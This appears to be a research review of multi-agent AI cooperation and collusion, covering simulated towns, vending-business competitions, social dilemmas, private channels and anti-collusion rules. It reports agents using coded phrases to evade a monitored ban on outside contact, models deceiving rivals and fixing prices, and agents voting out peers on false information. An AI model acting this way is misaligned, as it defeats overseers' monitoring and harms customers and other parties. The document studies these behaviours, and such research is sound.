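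The design of the town made crime easy. Every agent had tools for punching, stealing and arson. The arson tool's description labels it an extreme crime but adds "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The main prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence, one of four needs each agent has to maintain, but also warns that violence is criminal. An agent that burned a building may therefore have been playing a character. Every town had the same tools and prompts, so these alone can't explain the differences between models, but some models may be more willing than others to play such a character.

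Emergence builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a stake in the conclusion. According to Verdict, the company uses the study to argue that safeguards inside a model are not enough and that agents need guardrails based on formal verification, or mathematical proof that software obeys a rule. It has released its prompts, settings and logs, so other researchers can check the counts and try other mixtures.

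### The second Emergence World

Emergence published a second experiment in September 2026. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes seven towns with one model each and an eighth with a mix of models, all running for 16 days. The models were newer and included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

The all-Grok town died out on the fourth day, as it had in the first experiment. According to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This collapse, with a newer Grok model, makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. But both experiments used the same kind of town, so the result may not hold in a different world.

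This time, the researchers also disrupted the towns with phishing attacks and false information, such as a claim that human lawmakers were preparing to close the agents' world. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to remove another agent. These agents acted together easily, but easy agreement can also lead a group to accept a mistake.

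The agents developed shared expressions that nobody had taught them. One agent used the phrase "ledger remembers who" to warn that no action would go unpunished, and the phrase spread through its town, appearing nearly 5,000 times. Such a warning could support cooperation, because agents have more reason to behave well if they expect others to remember their actions. In the mixed town, "cold read" came to mean an independent check to settle a dispute, and agents used it 1,472 times. Models from different developers can therefore develop a shared convention, though they had all already learned from human writing.

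Some of this language became hard for people to follow. La Nación reports that, at the worst points, the researchers couldn't understand about 55% of messages in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, the share almost always stayed below 5%.

The Italian news agency AGI, in *Gli agenti IA si inventano un linguaggio e un gergo tutto loro* (2026), reports a more worrying case from a simulated town of Claude agents. The agents had found that contact with people outside the simulation could help their economy grow, but the researchers had forbidden such contact. When the system enforced the ban, the agents pursued the same aim but replaced the word "contact" with coded phrases. This looks like an attempt to get around monitoring, though most of the new vocabulary may have a simpler explanation. Niall Curry, a linguist outside the project,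 pointed out that abbreviations and shared terms reduce the amount of text agents need, and so the cost of their exchanges.

### Rival models in the vending business

The towns in Emergence World have no overall goal, which makes it hard to judge whether an agent is doing well. Vending-Bench Arena, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, has a clear goal. It is the competitive version of a single-player test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes that test, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place. They can email each other, trade and transfer money, but each is scored on its own final balance and is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise it.

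The July 2026 round included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that the models knew their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

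That one-cent cut can be very profitable. Suppose customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller earns $0.65 on a third of the bottles, or about $0.22 per bottle sold in the market. A seller at $2.14 earns $0.64 on every bottle, nearly three times as much, until its rivals respond. The models meet again each day, so the others could punish the cut, but the game has a known end at the close of the year. The game also doesn't enforce promises, whereas Hughes and colleagues gave their learning agents binding contracts.

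All three models broke agreements in this round. Opus 5 reportedly broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also proposed dividing the market while planning to undercut its rivals on the most profitable items. These counts would mean more if we knew how many agreements each model made, because a model that proposes many truces has more to break.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some accounts of the round, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), mistakenly put Opus 5 first by using its average over five runs of the single-player test, $11,182. One round is too little to show that breaking agreements made the models more money.

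The round took place as Anthropic was introducing Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can deceive people less often across many tasks and still mislead rivals in a game when instructed to win by any means.

Inc. describes an earlier round in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. Claude told one rival that it was already coordinating prices with another, which ran on GPT-5.2, and asked the first rival to join them in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret.

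This behaviour declined in Claude Opus 4.8 and returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors. The model had largely stopped deceiving others and seeking power over them, and it also made less money. In one run described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

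Andon Labs also ran Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, though both rivals had joined cartels in other rounds. A model that accepts such offers but seldom makes them could look competitive among similar models, then collude once grouped with a model that does make them. If so, testing each model alone, or against copies of itself, would underestimate how much a mixed group might collude.

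These deals are explicit agreements, so the Arena provides little evidence about whether the same models would keep prices high without talking. Fish and colleagues found that a pricing agent less willing to undercut earned less than its rival. A seller in the Arena that keeps to an agreed price floor when its rival undercuts it has the same problem, but also has a broken promise to respond to.

### People and AI agents paying for a public good

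A company that puts an AI agent among people can decide how the agent should treat them. Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami compared three options in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024). They added AI agents to simulated games among players whose strategies evolved, with strategies that earned more becoming more common. In the first version, the AI agents always had to cooperate. In the second, each player controlled how likely its AI agents were to cooperate, and this setting evolved too. In the third, the AI agents imitated the players.

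Cooperation can take hold once *r*, the factor that multiplies the common pot, exceeds a critical value. Only imitation lowered that value, making cooperation easier to achieve. Requiring the AI agents to cooperate, or letting players control them, did not lower it.

A simplified game shows why. Three people and two AI agents can each put one unit into a pot, which is then quadrupled and divided equally among all five. Each participant therefore receives 0.80 units for every unit put into the pot.

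- If the AI agents must give, their two units pay 1.60 to each person, including those who give nothing. A person who adds a unit still gets back only 0.80 of it, so keeping the money remains the better choice.
- If an owner controls an AI agent and pays for its contributions, the owner also gets back only 0.80 of each unit the agent gives, and does better to make it keep the money. If somebody else pays, the owner gains by making the agent give, but still has no reason to give anything personally.
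- If each AI agent copies one of the three people at random, a person who gives causes the two agents to give two-thirds of a unit between them on average. The pot grows by 1.67 units and the person gets back 1.33, so giving is now worthwhile.

In the first two cases, a person gains by giving only if *r* is above five, the number of participants. If the AI agents imitate the people, *r* only has to be above three, the number of people. The imitating agents make the group larger without weakening each person's incentive to give, because how much they give depends on what the people do.

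AI agents that always cooperate can still be useful. In the example, they make everyone richer, and in *OpenSocialJax*, a lone cooperative agent similarly kept the water clean for a group of different models. But they give people no new reason to contribute, and free riders benefit as much as anyone else.

The players in Hintze and Adami's model are simulated, and real people might respond differently. In the simulation, a strategy spreads if it earns more, even if no player understands why. A person would have to notice that the AI agents were following their example, which could be difficult in a large group. Many people also contribute for reasons other than money, so an AI agent that always gives might encourage some of them to give and lead others to let it contribute in their place.

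Imitation is also risky, because the AI agents copy selfish behaviour as readily as generous behaviour. If most people in a group give nothing, the agents will mostly give nothing too. A similar rule can harm customers in a market, because the fast price-matching programs described earlier discourage price cuts.

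## What changes when the players can send each other messages?

In Hintze and Adami's game, people would have to work out from the contributions alone that the AI agents were copying them. With messages, the agents could tell them directly, but people would then have to decide whether to believe them. Agents that can't send messages can still signal to each other through their moves, although this may lower their scores.

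### Moves as signals

In *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (Goodman, 2018), two Q-learning agents entered a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against five scripted players, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each player faced every other player once, without knowing its opponent's identity. The top scorer received everyone's points and the rest got nothing. The two learners shared any prize, so it made no difference which of them won.

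All the winning teams used the first two rounds to identify each other. One agent defected, then cooperated. Its partner recognised this opening and kept cooperating for the rest of the match while the first agent defected and collected the points. The Southampton programs described earlier did much the same, but their designers had written the signal.

The signal can lower the sender's score if the other player isn't a teammate. Against tit-for-tat, defecting and then cooperating earns 5 + 0 points, compared with 3 + 3 for cooperating twice. Against grim trigger, the defection ends cooperation for good.

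These penalties may explain why agents from separate training runs could recognise each other more often than not, unlike the self-play agents in Hanabi. In Hanabi, any colour hint works equally well in a private code, whereas an opening defection affects the score against every opponent. Another possible reason is that all the runs used the same five opponents. Goodman shows that agents can learn to signal through moves, but the shared prize had already given them a reason to work together.

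### What cheap talk can do

Cheap talk is communication that is non-binding, can't be verified and doesn't directly affect payoffs. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it should not change how players act. A player gains if the other cooperates, whatever it plans to do itself, so even a player who intends to defect would promise to cooperate. A player who believes that promise still earns more by defecting.

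Promises are more credible in the stag hunt described at the start, where a hunter who goes for a hare gets 0 points whatever the other does. That hunter gains nothing by promising to hunt the stag, so the other has little reason to suspect a lie. In another version, the hunters get 4 points each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares, and a hunter who goes for a hare while the other hunts the stag gets 3. A hare hunter then gains a point by persuading the other to hunt the stag, so the same promise is less convincing, even though both would still do best by hunting the stag together.

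Messages help only partly when players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed this for firms deciding whether to enter a market. Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, with prizes of $3 and $2, has the same structure. In one equilibrium without a focal point, each player calls the side it prefers 60% of the time, and their calls match 48% of the time.

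Suppose both players now announce a call first. If the announcements match, they stick to them; otherwise they fall back on the 60% rule. In equilibrium, each player announces its favourite about 69% of the time, and the chance that their final calls match rises to about 70%. Each further round of announcements helps less, and the chance never exceeds 80%, because each player keeps hoping that the other will give way.

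Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that players should sometimes believe what others say, but that talk does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. Talk is also more useful when a game is repeated, even in the prisoner's dilemma, because players can use messages to settle on one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

### Words and numbers in four games

Language models appear to use messages in the stag hunt much as the theory suggests. In a pilot study, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) put four different models in a four-player version of the game. They never cooperated without messages, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could send a single word. In groups of two pairs of related models, messages raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%. Related models apparently needed messages less, as one would expect if they tend to make similar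 choices.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether agents could manage without words. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the harmony game and snowdrift, either once or for ten rounds. In the harmony game, cooperating is always best. In snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a drift, and each would rather the other cleared the road but would clear it alone rather than stay stuck.

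Some pairs of agents could write to each other in English, some could send only ten numbers per round, with no assigned meaning, and some couldn't communicate. The researchers also tried random numbers to check whether the mere presence of numbers affected play. They told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, but didn't tell it which instruction its partner had received.

The table shows how cooperation changed with English and with ordinary decimal numbers.

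| Game | Single round | Last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Little effect | Lower between selfish agents with both English and numbers |
| Snowdrift | No visible effect | Low with English, numbers and silence alike |
| Stag hunt | Lower in mixed pairs with both English and numbers | Higher in mixed pairs with English only |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Lower in mixed pairs with both, but higher between selfish agents with English | Higher in mixed and selfish pairs with English only |

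In mixed pairs, with one cooperative and one selfish agent, messages may have lowered cooperation in a single round by warning the cooperative agent about its partner, though the experiment didn't test this. The increase in cooperation between selfish agents in a single prisoner's dilemma is harder to reconcile with the theory, since a promise there shouldn't change what either agent does.

Messages in decimal numbers had much less effect than English in the longer games. Over ten rounds, the rise and fall of cooperation with decimal numbers had a correlation of 0.49 with the pattern in English conversations. The correlation was 0.44 with no communication, so most of the similarity probably came from the games themselves.

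In the single-round harmony game, 65% of the numbers in the messages were 5, the payoff for mutual cooperation. This doesn't prove that the agents had developed a code, because an agent that copied figures from its instructions would produce the same pattern.

The snowdrift result calls for particular caution because the payoffs listed for that game are those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The study also covers only GPT-4o, which Buscemi and colleagues chose because its play was the most stable and closest to standard theory. Other models might make more or less use of the numbers.

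### A private channel within a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a private channel leads two agents to work against the rest of their team, even though having the same goal should give them little reason to. In one of its tasks, each member of a software team picks one job. The team earns points for finished jobs, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when an agent is badly suited to its job or two agents pick the same one. Because each agent chooses only once, the researchers can work out the best possible result and measure how far the team falls short of it, which they call regret.

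An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. To measure the pair's advantage, the researchers subtracted the pair's average regret from the average for the rest of the team. If the pair's average regret was 1 point and the others' was 4, the pair's advantage was 3. GPT-5.4 also rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

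In the main experiment, which covered 19 models, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the team's public one, but didn't suggest that they collude. The average collusion rating rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval (−0.52 to 1.19) includes zero, so the experiment didn't show that the channel helped them at the others' expense. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce.

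Even the higher rating may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one private exchange, an agent told its partner which job it wanted and suggested they avoid duplicates, which would also help the team. On one of the rating scales, coordination that could be normal cooperation scores 2. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

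With one model, GPT-4.1 mini, the pair's advantage did rise measurably, by 2.18 in 50 runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers picked this model because it had stood out in the first ten runs, so the figure may overstate the effect.

In their messages, agents often planned to collude, but then chose actions that didn't carry out the plan. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". It happened even when the researchers told a pair of Kimi K2 agents to maximise their joint reward. The pair gained little, even when it could choose first. The agents passed up better jobs, apparently because they coordinated poorly.

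In a hospital task, pairs instructed to collude succeeded more reliably if one of them controlled supplies that other departments needed. Pairs without that control could often do little to carry out their plans. Someone who read only the messages could therefore mistake a failed plan for successful collusion, and would need to check the agents' actions as well.

### Private channels between rivals

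Rivals have more to gain from a private conversation than teammates do. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language-model agents. The researchers told each agent to maximise its profit over eight rounds and provided an optional chat without suggesting a use for it. Agents on each of the 13 models tested used the chat to propose minimum prices or similar schemes. When sellers couldn't message each other, some made deals with individual buyers instead.

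One of the 13 models, o3, also rated how illegal the agents' conduct was, including that of agents running on o3. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. But the experiment has no reported games without a channel, so we can't tell how much the conversations raised prices. In Anthropic's pricing test, sellers still matched prices after losing their private channel.

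Zeng and Rudzicz compared scores before and after two rivals gained a private channel. One of their games was Liar's Bar, in which four players take turns putting down cards and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge a claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a greater risk of elimination. Two players who never challenge each other can therefore bluff more safely, while the other two remain exposed to challenges.

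Once small open-weight models could send each other messages, the colluding agents challenged claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and even more shared information about their cards. The pair could keep up these explicit agreements because they played many games together.

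The researchers also tracked how evenly the players' total scores were distributed. On their scale, 1 means all scores are equal, and a game in which two players had 30 points and the other two had 10 would score 0.75. In Liar's Bar, the channel lowered the final figure from 0.74 to 0.60. In Cleanup, it fell from 0.94 to 0.67, and the outsiders almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing other players. They may have stopped because the pair kept them frozen, but the figures don't establish the cause. The results come from three repetitions with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be with stronger models.

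### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz also measured how often models accepted the channel when offered it. They compared this with how often models accepted a secret hint, which gave the pair private advice such as not to challenge each other. In the basic offer, they described both tools as secret and unfair to the other players. A neutral version kept the access private but did not mention unfairness.

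| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
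| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The four newest models refused the channel more often than most of the older ones when it was described as unfair, but they all always accepted it when the description was neutral. Refusing a tool that is labelled unfair therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise the unfairness on its own. Someone who wanted two agents to collude would have no reason to include the warning.

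Other parts of the prompt also affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even neutral offers if the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even if that evaluator couldn't see its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down two useful tools that were open to every player, so its refusals may not have been only about fairness.

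GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the unfair hint, but only 3% of those offers produced an alliance, because the partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases, and Claude always refused. In a mixed group, one model that refuses can prevent many alliances, at least while the others keep choosing it as a partner.

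## Which rewards and rules bring cooperation without collusion?

Designers can't count on every mixed group to contain a model that refuses to collude, but they usually control the game's rules and often what the agents earn. Changes that help agents share an orchard can also help sellers keep prices high, so designers have to consider people outside the game as well as the players.

### Individual, shared and relative reward

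An agent with an individual reward earns only its own payoff. To see what sharing changes, suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma maximises

(1 − *a*) × its own payoff + *a* × the other player's payoff.

When *a* is 0, each player is selfish, and when it is 0.5, both want the highest combined payoff. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), a player facing a cooperator values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5(1 − *a*), so the two are equal at *a* = 0.4. Against a defector, cooperation is worth 5*a* and defection is worth 1, so the two are equal at *a* = 0.2. From 0.4 upwards, a player never does worse by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so it needs no threat or shared history to keep it cooperating.

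With a smaller stake, between 0.2 and 0.4, a player does best to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, much as in the snowdrift game. One player then does all the giving while the other benefits.

In larger groups, players need to share more of their rewards for cooperation to be worthwhile. Let *a* now be the weight on the average payoff of the other players in a public goods game with a doubled pot. With four players, the giver loses 0.5 on each unit and every other player gains 0.5, so giving is worthwhile when *a* is above 0.5. With ten players, the giver loses 0.8 and each of the others gains only 0.2, so the threshold rises to 0.8. This may help explain why a small stake in each other's rewards made almost no difference in the open orchard of *SocialJax*, while full sharing raised the harvest sixfold.

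With a relative reward, an agent earns its own payoff minus the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, while a defector facing a cooperator scores 5. Defection is always better, and even endless repetition gives two players no reason to cooperate, because mutual cooperation earns them no more than mutual defection. With three players, two can still form an alliance and gain at the expense of the third.

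In a market, the same rewards have the opposite merits: relative rewards discourage collusion, while shared rewards encourage it. In the pricing game described earlier, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65 earns about 41 and leaves its rival with about 20. If its reward is its profit minus its rival's, the cut earns it about 21, and a later price war that hurts both sellers equally doesn't reduce that reward. But if the sellers share their rewards equally, they act like a single monopolist and charge 1.92, without either having to deter the other from undercutting it.

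When the price rises from the competitive level of 1.47 to 1.92, the two sellers together gain about 23, while their customers lose about 39 by the standard measure of customer benefit for this demand formula. A shared reward that included customers would therefore favour the lower price. Whether sharing produces useful cooperation or collusion depends on whose payoffs the designer includes, but a platform seldom chooses its sellers' goals.

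### Free-riding and undeserved credit

Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. Suppose five agents share everything they collect. If one picks an apple, the shared reward rises by 1, but the other four may collect ten apples in one moment and none in the next, so the agent can hardly tell what its own action contributed. If it is standing still when the others do well, it is rewarded for the apples they collected and may learn to stand still. Hughes and colleagues warn that this spurious reward problem worsens as the number of agents increases.

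They also mention the "lazy agent" problem, in which some agents learn to do little. For example, when one agent already does a job well, a second agent's clumsy attempts may get in the way and lower the shared reward, so the second learns not to try. It has failed to learn how it could help. This looks like free-riding, but the agent isn't keeping anything for itself.

Rewarding agents for their individual contributions would give each a clearer signal, but someone has to measure those contributions. A vote among the agents, like the one on grants in Emergence World, can reward a persuasive claim as much as useful work. Shared reward may be impractical when agents belong to different firms that keep their results private. Agents trained to share rewards can also do badly with partners that don't, as the Melting Pot tests showed.

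Researchers who compare rewards need to keep the game itself the same. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides 20 environments where researchers can change the reward without changing the underlying payoffs. The reward can be private, cooperative or "integrated", which factors in how much the agents depend on each other. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms in every environment under all three settings. This design lets researchers check whether an algorithm cooperates because of the game's payoffs or only because the designer has added other agents' payoffs to its reward.

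### Guilt and envy

Instead of sharing rewards, a designer can penalise agents for unequal results. Hughes and colleagues borrowed this idea, called inequity aversion, from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With two players, each agent's reward is

own payoff − *α* × (how far it is behind) − *β* × (how far it is ahead).

The *α* term crudely models envy and the *β* term guilt. When an agent is ahead, the formula simplifies to (1 − *β*) × its own payoff + *β* × the other's, which is reward sharing. When it is behind, the formula becomes (1 + *α*) × its own payoff − *α* × the other's, which is closer to relative reward.

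In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt lowers the payoff from defecting against a cooperator to 5 − 5*β*, so cooperating is the better reply when *β* is above 0.4. Against a defector, however, cooperating earns 0 minus 5*α* for envy, while defecting earns 1. The game becomes a kind of stag hunt, in which both players cooperate if each expects the other to. With reward sharing above the same threshold of 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

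Agents in Cleanup and the harvest game earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare its running total with the others' totals, with older rewards counting for less. Guilt worked well in Cleanup because an agent that was ahead could quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produced apples for the others. But guilty agents were easy to exploit, and the method needed a large proportion of them in the group. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

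The results were reversed in the harvest game. Guilt brought only a small improvement, while a single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those that took too many apples. The fines cancelled much of the benefit, however, because each one reduced the group's total reward by as much as losing 51 apples.

In both games, the improvement disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for inequality. The timing probably matters because overharvesting and neglected cleaning do their damage slowly. An immediate penalty lets an agent learn from an action long before its full consequences appear.

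Inequity aversion has the same weakness as reward sharing if sellers compare their rewards only with each other's. In the pricing game, a *β* slightly above a third would make the price cut from 1.92 to 1.65 unprofitable. An envious seller would also gain from lowering the profit of a rival that had undercut it, and this kind of punishment can sustain high prices. Hughes and colleagues didn't test markets, but their formula gives no reason to expect fairness between sellers to help buyers.

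### Not knowing who is a friend

Designers can also vary agents' preferences during training and remove them afterwards. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, randomly divided agents into groups at the start of each training game and had group members share their rewards to varying degrees. Agents received imprecise information about these relationships, and some received more precise information than others. An agent unsure whether another was in its group had to watch how the other behaved.

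Baker then tested the agents with purely selfish rewards and no uncertainty. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary selfish learners settled on mutual defection. Agents trained with the random preferences cooperated with each other and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never appeared when group members shared rewards equally and knew exactly how they were related. This fits the later result by Weis and colleagues, whose learners stopped cooperating when they knew from the start who they were playing with.

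The agents also learned to respond to something like reputation. In one test, an agent watched another player's games before meeting it in the final round. The agent usually matched what it had seen the other player do, whether that was cooperating or defecting.

Another game, Oasis, had enough food for only two of its three agents. The agents could attack each other, and their only goal was to stay alive. Those trained with random preferences died less often and earned more on average than selfish learners. But one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, because the other two teamed up to keep it away from the food. Some deaths were unavoidable, but among selfish learners they were spread fairly evenly. The average reward alone doesn't show this difference.

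In Oasis, 1,000 training iterations required about 3.8 million games, and even then the pairs controlled the food less reliably than agents trained in fixed teams.

### Four rules tested on language models

Changing rewards is difficult when agents come from different developers, but a game's operator can still change the rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts across the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. Six language models played in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points.

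With repetition, a model played several rounds with the same partners. With reputation, it changed partners every round but could see their recent actions. A fuller version of reputation also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, which can reveal whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish a defector.

A mediator is a program to which players can delegate their moves. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used here, two players who delegate earn 3 each. If one of them chooses its own move instead, it earns at most 1. Whatever the other player does, delegating never earns less than defecting.

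Contracts can change the payoffs so that cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. If a defector has to pay 2.5 to a cooperator, defecting against a cooperator earns 2.5 instead of 5, while cooperating still earns 3. Against a defector, cooperating now earns 2.5 and defecting earns 1.

The table gives average results, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

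| Rule | All six models equally common | After higher-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediators and contracts can all support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, future rounds must also be likely enough. Mutual defection remains possible under all four, so the differences in the table show how the models played under rules that should, in theory, be equally able to support cooperation.

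Reputation gave the weakest results. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Giving them the fuller record, which should help them distinguish greed from punishment, made the results slightly worse. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. The models apparently had trouble using the information, so these results don't show that reputation would fail among better players.

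The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to a good mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts when all models were equally common.

Contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if every player had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under this rule.

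The last column is encouraging because it suggests that users who switch to higher-earning models would end up with models that cooperate. Without any added rule, the same process drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the models didn't learn or change in the simulation, and an agent trained to exploit one of these rules might behave very differently.

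### Contracts between learning agents

Learning agents can also use contracts to pay each other for useful work. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposed a contract, which took effect only if every other agent accepted it. In Cleanup, for example, the proposer could offer a payment for each piece of waste removed, with the other agents sharing the cost. An agent could still choose not to clean, but it would not be paid. The contracts in Gifting, by contrast, forced players to take the actions they had promised.

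If one agent proposes the contract and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, selfish agents should always reach the outcome with the highest total payoff, but they may share it very unequally. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators earn 6 together, and a player that rejects the contract can expect to earn 1. The proposer can therefore demand a signing fee that leaves the other player with 1 and itself with 5. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't reliably solve this, because they may then choose contracts that improve their own bargaining position but lower the total.

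The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Ordinary learning was enough for contracts to work well in the simpler games, but it was less reliable in Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent early in training doesn't yet know how to do well under a given contract, so it may reject a good one.

Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, the agents did at least as well as a single program trained to control all of them, except in a two-player harvest game with so much space that there was hardly a dilemma.

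Letting agents give each other rewards without a contract was much less effective. Once the cleaning is done, a selfish agent has no reason to reward it unless a contract already commits it to do so.

The designers made the problem easier by deciding what a contract could mention. They had already worked out that removing waste was the service worth buying, so the agents only had to find a good price for it. In a less familiar world, finding the right thing to pay for could be harder than finding the price.

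### Measures against collusion

The proof by Tewolde and colleagues also applies to sellers, since every seller is better off with high prices than with competition. They warn that the rules they tested could support collusion, so a market may need other rules that make high prices harder to maintain.

A platform could steer customers towards sellers that cut their prices. Suppose both sellers in the pricing game charge 1.92, and the platform shows only the cheaper offer, or both if they tie. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.80 is then the only one shown for one round and earns about 55, whereas the best price cut without this rule earns 41.

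However, the rule also makes a price war worse, because competition now pushes the price down to cost and profits to zero. Under grim trigger, the two effects almost cancel. Sellers can still sustain the high price if *d*, the weight they give to the next round, is at least (55 − 33.75)/55, or about 0.39, as before.

Protecting the price-cutter for longer raises the threshold further. If the platform showed only that seller for two rounds, whatever its rival charged, the threshold would rise to about 0.62, and with ten rounds it would rise to about 0.91. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied steering rules with theory and simulated Q-learning sellers in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. Their simulations also suggested that a platform may have to consider past behaviour to get the full benefit.

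Idowu and colleagues take further measures from the law and practice of human markets. One is a penalty for suspected collusion, which could lower an agent's reward, take away its tools or memory, or exclude it from the market. They describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms were penalized for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A real authority would need a trustworthy benchmark, because an average taken only from colluding sellers would be too high.

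Penalties also require someone to identify the offender. A developer can slightly change a penalised agent and release it under a new name, and there is no agreed point at which it becomes a different agent. If two sellers reach high prices by reacting to each other, it may be unclear which of them to penalise.

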